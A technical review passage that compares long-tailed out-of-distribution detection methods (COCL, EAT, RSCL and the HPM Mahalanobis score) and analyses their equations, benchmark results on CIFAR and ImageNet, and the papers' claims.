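where $r(x)$ is the density ratio of the ideal detector, with each known class weighted by its share of the training data. The score therefore ranks images exactly as that detector does, including its mistakes. In the earlier example, with $\gamma = 0.05$, the truck gets an outlier probability of 38% and the outlier that resembles an airplane gets 4%.

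COCL adds two training losses and a correction at test time to deal with this. By default, Miao and colleagues treat the rarest 40% of classes as the tail and the most common 40% as the head. In CIFAR10-LT, this leaves the deer and dog classes in neither group.

### Tail prototypes

The contrastive loss in PASCL needs other trucks in the batch to pull a truck towards, and there are seldom any. COCL trains with batches of 128 known images, which contain a truck only about every other time. Miao and colleagues therefore give each tail class a prototype, a vector that the network learns along with its weights and that is available at every step. For a tail image $x$ whose class has the prototype $m_x$, the loss is

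$$\mathcal{L}_t(x) = -\log \frac{\exp\big(h(x)^{\top} m_x/t\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\big(h(x)^{\top} m/t\big) + \sum_{x'}\exp\big(h(x)^{\top} h(x')/t\big)} .$$

The published equation omits the minus sign. The sum over $m$ covers all tail prototypes, the sum over $x'$ covers the 256 outliers in the batch, and the temperature $t$ is 0.07. The loss pulls a truck image towards the truck prototype and away from the outliers and the prototypes of the other tail classes. It never uses outliers as anchors.

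A prototype guarantees a positive at every step, but it adds no information about trucks. The network learns it from the same fifty photographs.

### A margin between outliers and head classes

The other training loss addresses outliers that receive head-class labels. Its anchor is an outlier $x'$, and it compares two squared distances:

$$\mathcal{L}_h(x') = \max\Big(0,\; \lVert h(x') - h(x^p)\rVert^2 - \lVert h(x') - h(x^n)\rVert^2 + 1\Big).$$

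Here $x^p$ is the outlier in the batch farthest from $x'$, and $x^n$ is a randomly chosen head image. The loss reaches zero only when the squared distance from $x'$ to the head image exceeds the squared distance to the farthest outlier by at least 1. This gathers the outliers into one region and keeps airplanes and automobiles out of it. In Miao and colleagues' view, the outlier class already pulls outliers together, which Wang and colleagues had advised against, and the margin loss only extends that effect.

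The full training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OCL}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_t + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_h$. Changing the margin from 1 to 0.5 or 2 moves AUROC on CIFAR10-LT by at most 0.2 points.

### Calibration with an outlier prior of 1

COCL's third component works only at test time. It is logit adjustment extended to the outlier class:

$$\tilde p_{K+1}(x) = \frac{e^{f_{K+1}(x)}/\pi_{K+1}^{\tau}}{e^{f_{K+1}(x)}/\pi_{K+1}^{\tau} + \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c(x)}/\pi_c^{\tau}}, \qquad \pi_{K+1} = 1,\quad \tau = 1 .$$

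The training set has no genuine outliers to count, so Miao and colleagues set the outlier prior to 1, the sum of the known classes' priors. They reason that detecting outliers should matter as much as classifying known images.

Setting the outlier prior to 1 does not affect the reported detection results. Any other value would multiply the ratio between the outlier term and the sum over known classes by the same constant for every image, so the order of the scores would not change, and neither would AUROC or the two error rates. The prior matters only when the threshold is fixed in advance.

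Dividing by the known priors changes the order of the images. For an ideal network, the calibrated score ranks images by the density ratio with equal class priors, which is the exact correction for a balanced test set. The truck's outlier probability falls from 38% to 0.25%, while the outlier's falls only from 4% to 1.6%, so the outlier now correctly ranks above the truck. Logit adjustment works better with an outlier class than with outlier exposure, because it distorts the flat outputs of outlier exposure.

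Miao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the derivatives. If the truck and airplane logits are equal, a small rise in the truck logit lowers the calibrated outlier score 100 times as much as the same rise in the airplane logit. This helps as long as real trucks get higher truck logits than outliers do, but it also sharply lowers the score of an outlier that looks slightly like a truck.

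### Which parts of COCL matter

Miao and colleagues tested the components separately. The table gives their results on CIFAR10-LT.

| Components | AUROC | False acceptance rate | Accuracy | Tail accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class alone | 89.91 | 41.13 | 74.48 | 56.52 |
| Tail prototypes | 91.23 | 34.27 | 74.58 | 57.10 |
| Margin loss | 91.08 | 35.28 | 74.61 | 56.92 |
| Both training losses | 91.74 | 33.85 | 75.20 | 57.30 |
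| Calibration | 92.06 | 34.41 | 79.40 | 76.57 |
| All | 93.28 | 30.88 | 81.56 | 77.90 |

Calibration alone raises tail accuracy by 20 points and cuts the false acceptance rate by nearly 7 points. The two training losses together cut false acceptance by slightly more, but they raise tail accuracy by less than a point. On the larger benchmarks, calibration also raises tail accuracy, from 12.06% to 28.44% on CIFAR100-LT and from 8.02% to 26.03% on ImageNet-LT, while the training losses add less than 2 points on either.

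Calibration doesn't change any weights, so the network's outputs must already have separated many trucks from other classes. This is evidence against the idea that the training set simply had too few trucks to learn from. Calibration raises tail accuracy on CIFAR10-LT by 20 points but overall accuracy by only 4.9, so the other classes lose 5 to 10 points, depending on whether the tail figure covers 40% or half of the classes.

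COCL's gains over a plain outlier class also shrink as the training data become more balanced, which is what one would expect if the method mainly corrects the effects of skew. On CIFAR10-LT, it lowers the false acceptance rate by 10.3 points at an imbalance ratio of 100, 4.5 points at 50 and 2.4 points at 10.

### EAT: several outlier classes

A single outlier class has to cover street numbers, landscapes, textures and anything else the system might meet. Wei, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *EAT*, published in 2024, argue that such a mixed collection is hard to fit into one class. (Their lead author is not the Wei behind Open-sampling.)

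The objection has some geometric support. The final layer computes each logit as a linear function of the features, so the region where a single outlier class gets a high probability is convex: it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. If outliers lie on opposite sides of the trucks in feature space, a region that contains all the outliers also contains the trucks between them. A network can avoid this by moving its training outliers to one side, but new kinds of outliers may not end up there. With several outlier classes, the network can cover several separate regions.

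EAT adds 3 outlier classes for CIFAR10-LT and 30 for the other two benchmarks. The auxiliary outliers have no labels to sort them into these classes, so the network supplies them. At each training step, an outlier's *virtual label* is whichever outlier class currently has the highest logit:

$$\tilde y(x') = \arg\max_{K < c \le K+m} f_c(x'),$$

where $m$ is the number of outlier classes. An ordinary cross-entropy loss with weight 0.05 then trains the network to predict that label. If the three outlier logits for a landscape are 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, the landscape gets the label of the class with logit 1.0, and training raises that logit further. The labels can change from step to step and have no meaning of their own, so the OOD score is the sum of the outlier-class probabilities. EAT averages this sum over three classifiers that share the same features but start from different random weights.

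The loss does not require the network to use all the outlier classes. If one class had the highest logit for every outlier, EAT would behave like a method with a single outlier class.

### Tail images on borrowed backgrounds

EAT also makes new tail images with CutMix, a technique that cuts a patch from one picture and pastes it onto another:

$$x_{\text{new}} = M \odot x_b + (1-M) \odot x_f .$$

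The foreground $x_f$ is a tail image, and the background $x_b$ is a head image or an outlier. The mask $M$ is 1 where the background stays visible and 0 where a patch of the foreground covers it. The new image keeps the tail label. For example, a truck might appear in front of a forest taken from the outlier set. The network also trains on forests labeled as outliers, so it has to use the truck to tell the two apart. A patch may miss the truck, which makes the label wrong, so Wei and colleagues give the new images a weight of only 0.05.

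After this training, they freeze the feature extractor and fine-tune the classifiers on known images with logit adjustment, for ten epochs on the CIFAR sets and one on ImageNet-LT.

### The gradient-noise argument

Wei and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for preferring virtual labels to outlier exposure. They treat the gradient from each outlier as noise added to the gradient of the classification loss. With respect to the network's weights $\theta$, this noise is

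$$g_{\text{EAT}} = -\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_{\tilde y}(x')}{p_{\tilde y}(x')}, \qquad g_{\text{OE}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_c(x')}{p_c(x')} .$$

The EAT paper describes the noise from outlier exposure as constant, whereas the direction of EAT's noise depends on the virtual label. According to the paper, this dependence helps training escape poor local minima.

The formulas are correct gradients of the two losses, but they do not support the contrast, because the outlier exposure gradient also depends on the image $x'$ and the current weights, and so also changes at every step. The paper also claims that virtual labels make the model more cautious about assigning outliers to known classes. That claim needs no argument about noise, because any probability assigned to the outlier classes is unavailable to the known ones.

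### Results and ablations for EAT

On CIFAR10-LT, EAT reaches an AUROC of 92.87%, a false rejection rate of 28.83% and an accuracy of 81.31%. These results improve on PASCL's by 1.9, 4.5 and 4.2 points, respectively. On CIFAR100-LT, EAT's figures are 75.45%, 64.01% and 46.23%. On ImageNet-LT, EAT's AUROC is 1.8 points higher than PASCL's, but their false rejection rates are about the same. At an imbalance ratio of 50 on CIFAR10-LT, PASCL has the lower false rejection rate, 22.80% against EAT's 24.03%.

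Wei and colleagues also count how many known images a system both accepts and labels correctly when it catches 95% of outliers. On CIFAR100-LT, even EAT, the best of the three methods, averages only 2,540 of 10,000, compared with 2,358 for PASCL and 2,215 for outlier exposure.

They removed EAT's components one at a time and tested each version with SVHN house numbers as the outliers. Each cell gives the false rejection rate, then accuracy.

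| Version | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Full EAT | 9.87 / 81.31 | 47.78 / 46.23 |
| Without virtual labels | 47.46 / 77.48 | 63.58 / 46.68 |
| Without fine-tuning | 16.87 / 78.49 | 54.53 / 43.34 |
| Without CutMix | 14.92 / 79.63 | 55.89 / 43.93 |
| One classifier instead of three | 13.86 / 80.38 | 52.86 / 45.82 |

Removing the virtual labels hurts detection by far the most, but this doesn't show that several outlier classes are better than one. On the same outliers, Wang and colleagues measured a false rejection rate of about 16% for plain outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, a third of the 47% for EAT without virtual labels. That version of EAT therefore seems to lack effective outlier training of any kind. A fair test would replace the three outlier classes with one and leave the rest of EAT unchanged.

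Other comparisons are also inconclusive. Wei and colleagues varied the number of outlier classes on CIFAR10-LT and found that performance changed little. Wang and colleagues found on the same dataset that NTOM, which adds one class, had a lower false rejection rate than SOFL, which adds several. *Refined Separate Class Learning* reports the opposite order from its reruns, with 33.7% for SOFL and 36.5% for NTOM.

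### Refined Separate Class Learning: a temperature for each class

*Refined Separate Class Learning*, a September 2025 preprint that appeared in CVPR Findings in 2026, returns to a single outlier class. Its method, RSCL, also uses separate losses for tail and head classes, and it changes two things that earlier methods kept fixed.

One is the temperature in the contrastive losses, which PASCL and COCL keep the same for every class. The paper argues that this makes the losses pull and push equally strongly on classes of very different sizes, and it shows that detection on CIFAR100-LT varies with the temperature. Miao and colleagues had called COCL stable to changes in temperature, although its false acceptance rate on CIFAR10-LT ranged from 30.3% to 35.7% across five values.

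RSCL lowers the temperature during training, and lowers it more for larger classes:

$$t_c = t\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{e}{E}\,\hat n_c}\right), \qquad \hat n_c = \frac{n_c}{\sqrt{\sum_j n_j^2}} .$$

Here $e$ is the current epoch, $E$ is the total number of epochs and $t$ is 0.1. By the end of training on CIFAR10-LT, the temperature is 0.011 for airplanes, 0.068 for deer and 0.091 for trucks.

The effect on head classes is strong. In the head loss, an outlier $x'$ is pulled towards a learned outlier vector $w$ and pushed away from the head images $a$ in the batch:

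$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}(x') = -\log \frac{\exp\big(h(x')^{\top} w/t\big)}{\exp\big(h(x')^{\top} w/t\big) + \sum_{a}\exp\big(h(x')^{\top} h(a)/t_{c(a)}\big)} .$$

With a single temperature of 0.1, an airplane would count as much as a perfect match with $w$ only if its similarity to the outlier were 1. At 0.011, a similarity of about 0.1 is enough, so even a faint resemblance to an airplane produces a strong push.

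The effect on tail classes is less clear. The tail loss resembles PASCL's, with added prototypes, and uses a temperature of $t_c$ to compare an anchor with tail images but 0.1 to compare it with outliers. The aim is to make each tail class more compact. The temperature hardly changes for trucks. It does change for deer, but this also reduces the weight of the outliers. If an outlier and another deer both have a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor, they would count equally if the loss used a single temperature. At the end of RSCL training, the outlier counts only 1.4% as much as the deer, so the loss does less to separate outliers from deer.

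The paper justifies the square root on the grounds that a linear rule would change the temperatures of tail classes too aggressively. Under the formula, however, a linear rule would change them less, because $\hat n_c$ is below 1 and therefore smaller than its square root. A linear rule would leave the truck temperature at 0.099. The square root still performs better, with an AUROC of 93.46% against 92.15% on CIFAR10-LT and 76.11% against 75.05% on CIFAR100-LT.

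### Mining outliers

RSCL also selects the auxiliary outliers used in training. For a batch of $B$ known images, it draws $3B$ outliers and ranks them by the total probability that the model gives to tail classes. The top third counts as tail-like, the bottom third as head-like and the middle third as neutral. For the first three quarters of training, RSCL takes an equal number from each third. For the last quarter, it uses only the neutral ones, which the paper describes as the hardest to classify.

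During the first three quarters, this is close to random selection, which would also draw about a third of each kind from the same candidates. Most of the benefit of mining probably comes from the final quarter. The groups are also relative, so if a model rates nearly all outliers as head-like, the "neutral" ones are head-like too.

The ablation on CIFAR100-LT shows how much each change adds to the outlier class.

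| Components | AUROC | False rejection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class alone | 73.93 | 64.90 | 39.94 |
| Head and tail losses, one temperature | 74.15 | 65.81 | 40.11 |
| With outlier mining | 75.29 | 63.33 | 41.70 |
| With class-wise temperatures | 75.23 | 64.88 | 42.05 |
| With both | 76.11 | 62.86 | 42.81 |

Without the refinements, the head and tail losses add almost nothing to AUROC and slightly worsen the false rejection rate. Miao and colleagues found that their own pair of losses raised AUROC by 2.5 points on the same benchmark. The benefit of separate head and tail losses thus depends heavily on their design.

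### RSCL compared with COCL and EAT

*Refined Separate Class Learning* reports that its method, RSCL, has the best detection results of the methods it compares. However, it reran COCL without calibration and EAT without fine-tuning, citing fairness because RSCL has neither step. The table compares these reruns with the original results. Each cell gives AUROC, then accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
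|---|---|---|---|
| EAT, original | 92.87 / 81.31 | 75.45 / 46.23 | 69.84 / 46.79 |
| EAT, without fine-tuning | 90.98 / 78.74 | 72.97 / 42.71 | 69.55 / 43.74 |
| COCL, original | 93.28 / 81.56 | 78.25 / 46.41 | 71.85 / 51.11 |
| COCL, without calibration | 91.66 / 74.87 | 74.68 / 41.80 | 72.10 / 42.71 |
| RSCL | 93.46 / 79.14 | 76.11 / 42.81 | 78.90 / 46.19 |

RSCL detects outliers much better than the original versions on ImageNet-LT and slightly better on CIFAR10-LT, but on CIFAR100-LT the original COCL has an AUROC 2.1 points higher. The paper's claim that RSCL still detects outliers better therefore holds on only two of the three benchmarks. Both original methods also classify known images more accurately than RSCL on all three. Calibration needs no training and would be easy to add to RSCL, so comparing the methods with calibration would be more useful than removing it from COCL.

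On CIFAR100-LT, RSCL's lead over COCL without calibration also shrinks as the training data become more balanced, from 1.4 points of AUROC at an imbalance ratio of 100 to 0.4 at 50 and 0.2 at 20.

### Outliers that resemble the known classes

Unknown objects that look much like known ones are the hardest test for an outlier class. When Miao and colleagues trained on CIFAR100-LT and used CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 62.60%, the plain outlier class 60.29% and COCL 62.05%. They attribute the poor results to the similarity of the two datasets. For example, CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks and buses, and CIFAR-10 includes trucks and automobiles.

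Similarity can't be the only difficulty, because the plain outlier class also does worse than outlier exposure on house numbers, which look like nothing in CIFAR-100. Its AUROC there is 78.64%, compared with 81.82% for outlier exposure. COCL reaches 89.20% on house numbers, more than making up the loss, but it doesn't make up the loss on CIFAR-10 images.

COCL trails outlier exposure by only half a point on the CIFAR-10 images, and outlier exposure itself barely works there, accepting 93.5% of the outliers at a threshold where random scores would accept 95%. RSCL does slightly better than outlier exposure in its own comparison, with an AUROC of 63.14% against 62.07%. These results are therefore weak evidence for preferring a uniform target. They mainly show that training on random web images does little to separate unknown objects from similar known ones, whichever loss is used.

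An outlier class works much better on inputs that are far from any known class. Miao and colleagues tested CIFAR10-LT models on computer-generated blobs with sharp edges. Outlier exposure did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 43.80%, while the plain outlier class reached 96.87%. A skin clinic instead needs to detect outliers that are close to known classes. MARVEL, whose classifiers also have outlier outputs, did this poorly when the outliers were skin diseases withheld from training.

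## The view that the features are adequate and the distance score misreads them

Jiang and colleagues showed that a trained network can contain information about tail images that its usual score does not use. In a May 2026 preprint, Peng and colleagues claim more broadly that a plain classifier, trained on long-tailed data without any outliers, already computes features that separate many outliers from known images. They argue that the Mahalanobis distance performs badly on such features because of how it measures them.

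Peng and colleagues' plain classifier, PC-ERM, uses ordinary cross-entropy with logit adjustment in the loss. On CIFAR10-LT, the unmodified distance gives it an AUROC of 46.49%, slightly worse than chance. When they change the distance and keep the same network, AUROC rises to 85.67%. On CIFAR100-LT, it rises from 50.40% to 78.35%.

The distance works well on balanced data. Lee, Lee and colleagues proposed it as an OOD score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) and tested it on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the outliers. The basic version reached an AUROC of 93.92%, compared with 89.88% for MSP. Peng and colleagues trace the distance's failure on long-tailed data to the length of the feature vectors and to covariances estimated from too few images.

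### Feature length and class frequency

In the models that Peng and colleagues plotted, tail-class feature vectors were 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as head-class ones. Suppose a truck (tail class) and an airplane (head class) differ from their class means by the same angle, but the truck's features are 1.49 times as long. The truck is then 1.49 times as far from its mean, and its squared distance is 2.2 times as large. A shared covariance corrects little of this difference, because 93% of the CIFAR10-LT training images used to estimate it come from head classes. The detector may therefore flag a truck that is as typical of its class as the airplane is.

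Other work describes the opposite pattern. Anudeep and Sundaresan, for example, remark that frequent classes tend to have longer features. *Feature-Balanced Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Li, Cheung and Jiang, 2023) proposes a loss that lengthens tail features to improve classification.

*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) uses a theoretical model to show how tail features can become longer. The model treats the features of every training image as free variables and penalises the squared length of both the features and the classifier's weight vectors. A logit is the product of a feature vector and a weight vector, so a class can reach the required logit with short features and a long weight vector, or the reverse. The penalty counts each image's features separately but each class's weight vector only once, so shortening the features reduces the penalty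 more in a class with many images. For four classes with 50, 50, 5 and 5 images, the small classes' features in the solution are about 1.5 times as long as the large classes' features.

Hasegawa and Sato (2023), in *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, found the same pattern in real networks, but only in those trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In those networks, the mean features of the most frequent classes were a fifth to a half as long as those of the rarest. Feature length had almost no relation to class size without weight decay.

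Hasegawa and Sato also report that the pattern did not occur with test images. This suggests another way the same error could arise. If training trucks have long features and new trucks do not, a new truck's feature lies far from the truck mean even when both point in the same direction. Peng and colleagues do not say whether they measured training or test images. Scaling all features to the same length would remove the problem in either case.

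The difference in feature lengths depends on the training loss as well as the class frequencies. In *On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations for Label-Imbalanced Data*, Behnia, Kini and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for feature lengths and angles under logit-adjusted losses. They found that suitable settings arrange the classes symmetrically at any imbalance ratio.

### Covariances estimated from a few images

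A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ images has rank at most $n-1$, because the deviations from their mean sum to zero. The 50 truck images in CIFAR10-LT therefore vary in at most 49 of 512 directions, and the five images in each of the rarest CIFAR100-LT classes vary in at most 4. The largest class of CIFAR100-LT has 500 images, so no class in that dataset can give a full-rank covariance matrix.

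In the other 463 directions, the estimated variance for trucks is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. One workaround is to use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores those directions. An outlier that differs from the average truck only in those directions then gets a distance of zero, so the detector misses it. Another workaround is to add a small constant to every variance. Even a slight deviation in those directions then produces a very large distance, so the detector flags a new truck that differs slightly from the fifty it was fitted to.

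Researchers knew about this problem before they studied long-tailed detection. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) recommends using one covariance for all classes for this reason. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) reports that detection on CIFAR-100 became much worse with a separate covariance for each class and attributes this to the small number of images per class.

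### The hyperspherical pooled Mahalanobis score

Peng and colleagues call their modified score hyperspherical pooled Mahalanobis, or HPM. It takes a trained network and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the features $z(x)$ of every training image and scale them to length one, $u(x) = z(x)/\lVert z(x)\rVert$.
2. Compute the mean $\bar u_c$ of the scaled features in each class.
3. Subtract from each training image the mean of its own class, and estimate one covariance matrix from all the differences together:

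$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(u_i-\bar u_c\big)\big(u_i-\bar u_c\big)^{\!\top} + \lambda I .$$

4. Scale the features of the test image in the same way and take the smallest distance to any class mean:

$$s_{\text{HPM}}(x) = \min_c\,\big(u(x)-\bar u_c\big)^{\!\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(u(x)-\bar u_c\big).$$

$N$ is the number of training images, and $\lambda I$ is the ridge term, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction so that the inverse always exists. Peng and colleagues do not report the value of $\lambda$. For CIFAR100-LT, the pooled matrix is estimated from 10,847 images, while a separate covariance may be estimated from as few as five. The pooled matrix's median effective rank, roughly the number of directions with substantial variance, was about 115 across four models, compared with 3.3 for separate covariances of unscaled features.

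HPM is almost the same as an earlier score from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which also scales the features to length one and uses a shared covariance, but has no ridge term. Across 44 networks tested on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly balanced, scaling lowered the average false acceptance rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. For a ResNet18 trained on balanced CIFAR-100, the rate fell from 79.5% to 72.9%. Feature length therefore distorts the distance even when the training data has no long tail. In one of their models, outliers with short features lay close to the class means and were wrongly accepted as known images.

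Müller and Hein also examined which ImageNet images a detector wrongly rejected when it accepted 95% of them. The rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes without scaling and 728 with it, so scaling spreads wrong rejections more evenly across classes. Peng and colleagues cite this work but leave Mahalanobis++ out of their comparison.

### Limits of pooling

Pooling the covariance assumes that all classes vary in the same ways. In CIFAR10-LT, 40% of the images used to estimate it are airplanes and only 0.4% are trucks. If trucks vary in ways that airplanes, automobiles and birds do not, HPM still exaggerates the trucks' distance.

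HPM also leaves the class means unchanged, and a mean of five images is a poor estimate. If the features were Gaussian with a known common covariance, the expected squared distance of a new image from its own class mean would be $d(1+1/n)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of training images in the class. For 512 features, this is 513 for a class with 500 images and 614 for a class with five. The gap is about three times the standard deviation of the squared distances within a class. A large ridge term would shrink the gap, but typical images from the rarest classes would still tend to look more like outliers than typical head images.

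Anudeep and Sundaresan make a related objection to distance scores in general. They describe tail features as sparse, uneven in their directions and biased towards the head classes, and conclude that training has to change. Pooling compensates for the sparseness, but neither scaling nor pooling corrects a truck mean that lies too close to the automobile mean.

Peng and colleagues show that HPM improves detection overall. They do not report AUROC separately for head and tail classes, so their results do not show whether HPM stops the detector from flagging trucks.

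### Testing the two changes separately

The table gives AUROC for PC-ERM with every combination of the two changes, and with the two output-based scores that Peng and colleagues also tested.

| Score | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, original length, separate covariances | 46.49 | 50.40 |
| Distance, original length, pooled covariance | 45.39 | 54.81 |
| Distance, unit length, separate covariances | 77.65 | 71.95 |
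| Distance, unit length, pooled covariance (HPM) | 85.67 | 78.35 |
| Energy | 85.06 | 73.44 |
| MSP | 81.32 | 67.96 |

Scaling the features to the same length accounts for most of the gain, adding 31 points by itself on CIFAR10-LT. Pooling the covariance across classes loses a point when the features keep their original lengths but adds 8 once they have the same length. This is probably because a covariance estimated from one class adapts to the length of that class's features, while a pooled one cannot.

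The top row is a weak baseline. Peng and colleagues use a separate covariance for each class, while Lee and colleagues used a common one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features* points out that a detector with separate covariances should use the full log-likelihood, which includes a penalty for widely spread classes. Peng and colleagues leave out that penalty, so a widely spread class can give small distances to almost any image. The second row is closer to the original method and is no better on CIFAR10-LT, so the choice of baseline does not explain the failure there.

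The energy score is a more serious challenge to their argument. It reaches 85.06% AUROC on CIFAR10-LT with no changes, so scoring PC-ERM with energy would already have shown that PC-ERM separates outliers well. HPM adds only 0.6 points of AUROC, and Peng and colleagues do not report the variation between training runs. HPM's lead is clearer on FPR95, where it scores 46.38% against 50.50% for energy. On CIFAR100-LT, HPM leads energy by 4.9 points of AUROC.

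These results support the claim that a plain classifier's features contain much of the information needed for detection, but give less support to the claim that researchers had overlooked this information because of the distance score. Peng and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison with a balanced training set, which would show how much of the distance score's failure is due to the long tail.

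*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) offers some further support. It also leaves the trained network unchanged, and sets a small number of gradient-sensitive features to zero at test time. It reports better detection than earlier scores on a long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 50.

### Feature changes that leave the outputs unchanged

Distance scores can in principle use information that energy and MSP cannot. The final layer computes the logits as $f(x) = Wz(x) + b$, where $W$ has one row per class. With ten classes and 512 features, there are at least 502 independent directions $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Moving the features in any of these directions changes nothing in the output:

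$$W(z+v)+b = Wz+b .$$

For example, take a classifier with three features, whose two logits equal the first two features. Images with features (5, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 9) have the same logits and therefore the same energy and softmax probabilities. If all known images have a third feature near zero, a distance score can flag the second image, but no score computed from the logits can distinguish it from the first.

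Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, a different group from the one behind PASCL, studied this loss of information on ImageNet. They tested a score based only on the angle between an image's features and the directions that affect the logits. It detected texture images with an AUROC of 95.5%, better than the scores based on logits or probabilities. It did worse on iNaturalist species photographs, which they attribute to its lack of information about individual classes. Their own score combines the two sources:

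$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha\,\lVert z_{\perp}(x)\rVert - \log\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c(x)} .$$

Here $z_\perp(x)$ is the part of the features outside the main directions of variation in the training data, and $\alpha$ scales it to match the logits. The second term is the energy score. On one ImageNet model, the combined score had an average AUROC of 90.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier score.

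Peng and colleagues measured how much the features within each class vary in directions that do not affect the logits, and found that tail classes often varied more than head classes. But they measured absolute variation in unscaled features, which longer features alone would increase. A length ratio of 1.13 to 1.49 corresponds to a variance ratio of 1.3 to 2.2. Variation among known images also does not establish that outliers differ from them in those directions. A detector that used only those directions would test this, but they do not report one or test a combined score such as ViM.

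### HPM on other models

Peng and colleagues applied the same scores to networks from six specialised methods, and also retrained some of these networks without outliers. One method, DARL, reduces conflicts between the gradients of different training goals. The table gives AUROC, and "distance" is the distance score computed from unscaled features with separate covariances.

| Model | Outliers in training | CIFAR10-LT: distance | Energy | HPM | CIFAR100-LT: distance | Energy | HPM |
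|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATT | yes | 46.61 | 81.78 | 85.20 | 65.30 | 73.86 | 81.41 |
| AdaptOD | yes | 55.07 | 66.72 | 77.75 | 43.84 | 67.22 | 51.42 |
| COCL | yes | 62.31 | 89.75 | 89.20 | 44.98 | 73.46 | 71.40 |
| EAT | yes | 61.31 | 78.29 | 70.22 | 57.19 | 68.04 | 63.39 |
| PATT | no | 58.28 | 90.17 | 86.78 | 70.79 | 80.29 | 82.61 |
| PASCL | no | 66.01 | 87.08 | 88.89 | 55.71 | 76.20 | 79.30 |
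| DARL | no | 34.28 | 77.20 | 88.72 | 53.95 | 62.17 | 79.31 |
| AdaptOD | no | 66.98 | 73.87 | 79.36 | 61.27 | 70.96 | 72.82 |
| COCL | no | 72.04 | 76.38 | 70.58 | 42.21 | 70.04 | 76.86 |
| EAT | no | 66.50 | 65.39 | 65.58 | 60.77 | 63.60 | 70.09 |
| PC-ERM | no | 46.49 | 85.06 | 85.67 | 50.40 | 73.44 | 78.35 |

HPM beats energy in 15 of the 22 comparisons. Its largest gain is on DARL, where it leads energy by 11.5 points on CIFAR10-LT and 17.1 on CIFAR100-LT. That model's features contain information about outliers that energy does not capture.

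On CIFAR10-LT, HPM does worse than energy by 8.1 points on EAT trained with outliers and by 5.8 points on COCL trained without them. On that COCL model, it also does worse than the unmodified distance. On CIFAR100-LT, HPM does worse than energy on three of the four models trained with outliers but does better on all seven trained without them. Training with outliers acts directly on the models' outputs, which may explain why output-based scores remain competitive on models trained this way.

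The full results support scaling more consistently than pooling. With separate covariances, scaling the features raises AUROC in all 22 cases. Pooling the covariance of scaled features raises AUROC in 18 cases and lowers it by 2 to 6 points in the other four.

EAT, COCL and AdaptOD also have their own OOD scores, which this comparison does not use. With those scores, EAT and COCL reached about 93% on CIFAR10-LT in their original papers, although some of the outliers were different. The table therefore doesn't show that a plain classifier matches these methods when they run as designed.

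### The efficiency score

Peng and colleagues argue that the small remaining advantage of specialised training may not justify its cost. They summarise this with a Log Efficiency Score:

$$\text{LES} = \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{best AUROC}}{\text{training time}}\right),$$

where the best AUROC is the highest that any of the six scores reaches on a model. On CIFAR100-LT, PC-ERM has the highest LES, at 3.08. PATT without outliers has the best AUROC but an LES of only 2.03. These figures imply that PATT took about 12 times as long to train.

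The LES depends mostly on training time. The best AUROC of each model on CIFAR100-LT lies between 67% and 83%, a range that can change the logarithm by only 0.09, while the published LES values range from 1.80 to 3.08. If random guessing, with an AUROC of 50%, replaced PC-ERM's detector, its LES would fall to about 2.88 and still rank first, ahead of AdaptOD at 2.86. The ranking is therefore of little use for choosing a detector.

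Peng and colleagues also point out that PC-ERM retains about 95% of the best AUROC on CIFAR100-LT. Since chance is 50%, it is fairer to compare only the points above chance. PC-ERM has 28.4 and PATT has 32.6, so PC-ERM retains 87%. That is still a good result for a model that trains much faster, and the two AUROCs and the training times show this better than the combined score does.

### Similar outliers on ImageNet-100-LT

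The plain classifier does much worse on ImageNet-100-LT, a long-tailed set of 100 ImageNet classes. The outliers there come from other ImageNet classes, so they are closer to the known images than house numbers or textures are. Peng and colleagues report AUROC only for the unmodified distance and HPM.

| Model | Outliers in training | Distance | HPM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATT | yes | 46.73 | 81.04 | 59.70 |
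| COCL | yes | 41.74 | 81.45 | 42.45 |
| EAT | yes | 57.36 | 80.18 | 39.35 |
| PATT | no | 40.99 | 80.04 | 55.60 |
| COCL | no | 35.26 | 77.70 | 41.20 |
| EAT | no | 50.47 | 74.92 | 38.70 |
| PASCL | no | 43.17 | 88.26 | 66.30 |
| PC-ERM | no | 52.85 | 63.47 | 46.40 |

HPM improves on the unmodified distance for every model, by 23 to 45 points for the specialised models but only 11 for PC-ERM, the plain classifier. With HPM, PC-ERM is 25 points behind PASCL, although its LES of 2.42 is again the highest. COCL and EAT classify fewer images correctly than PC-ERM but detect outliers much better, so poor classification does not explain its weak detection.

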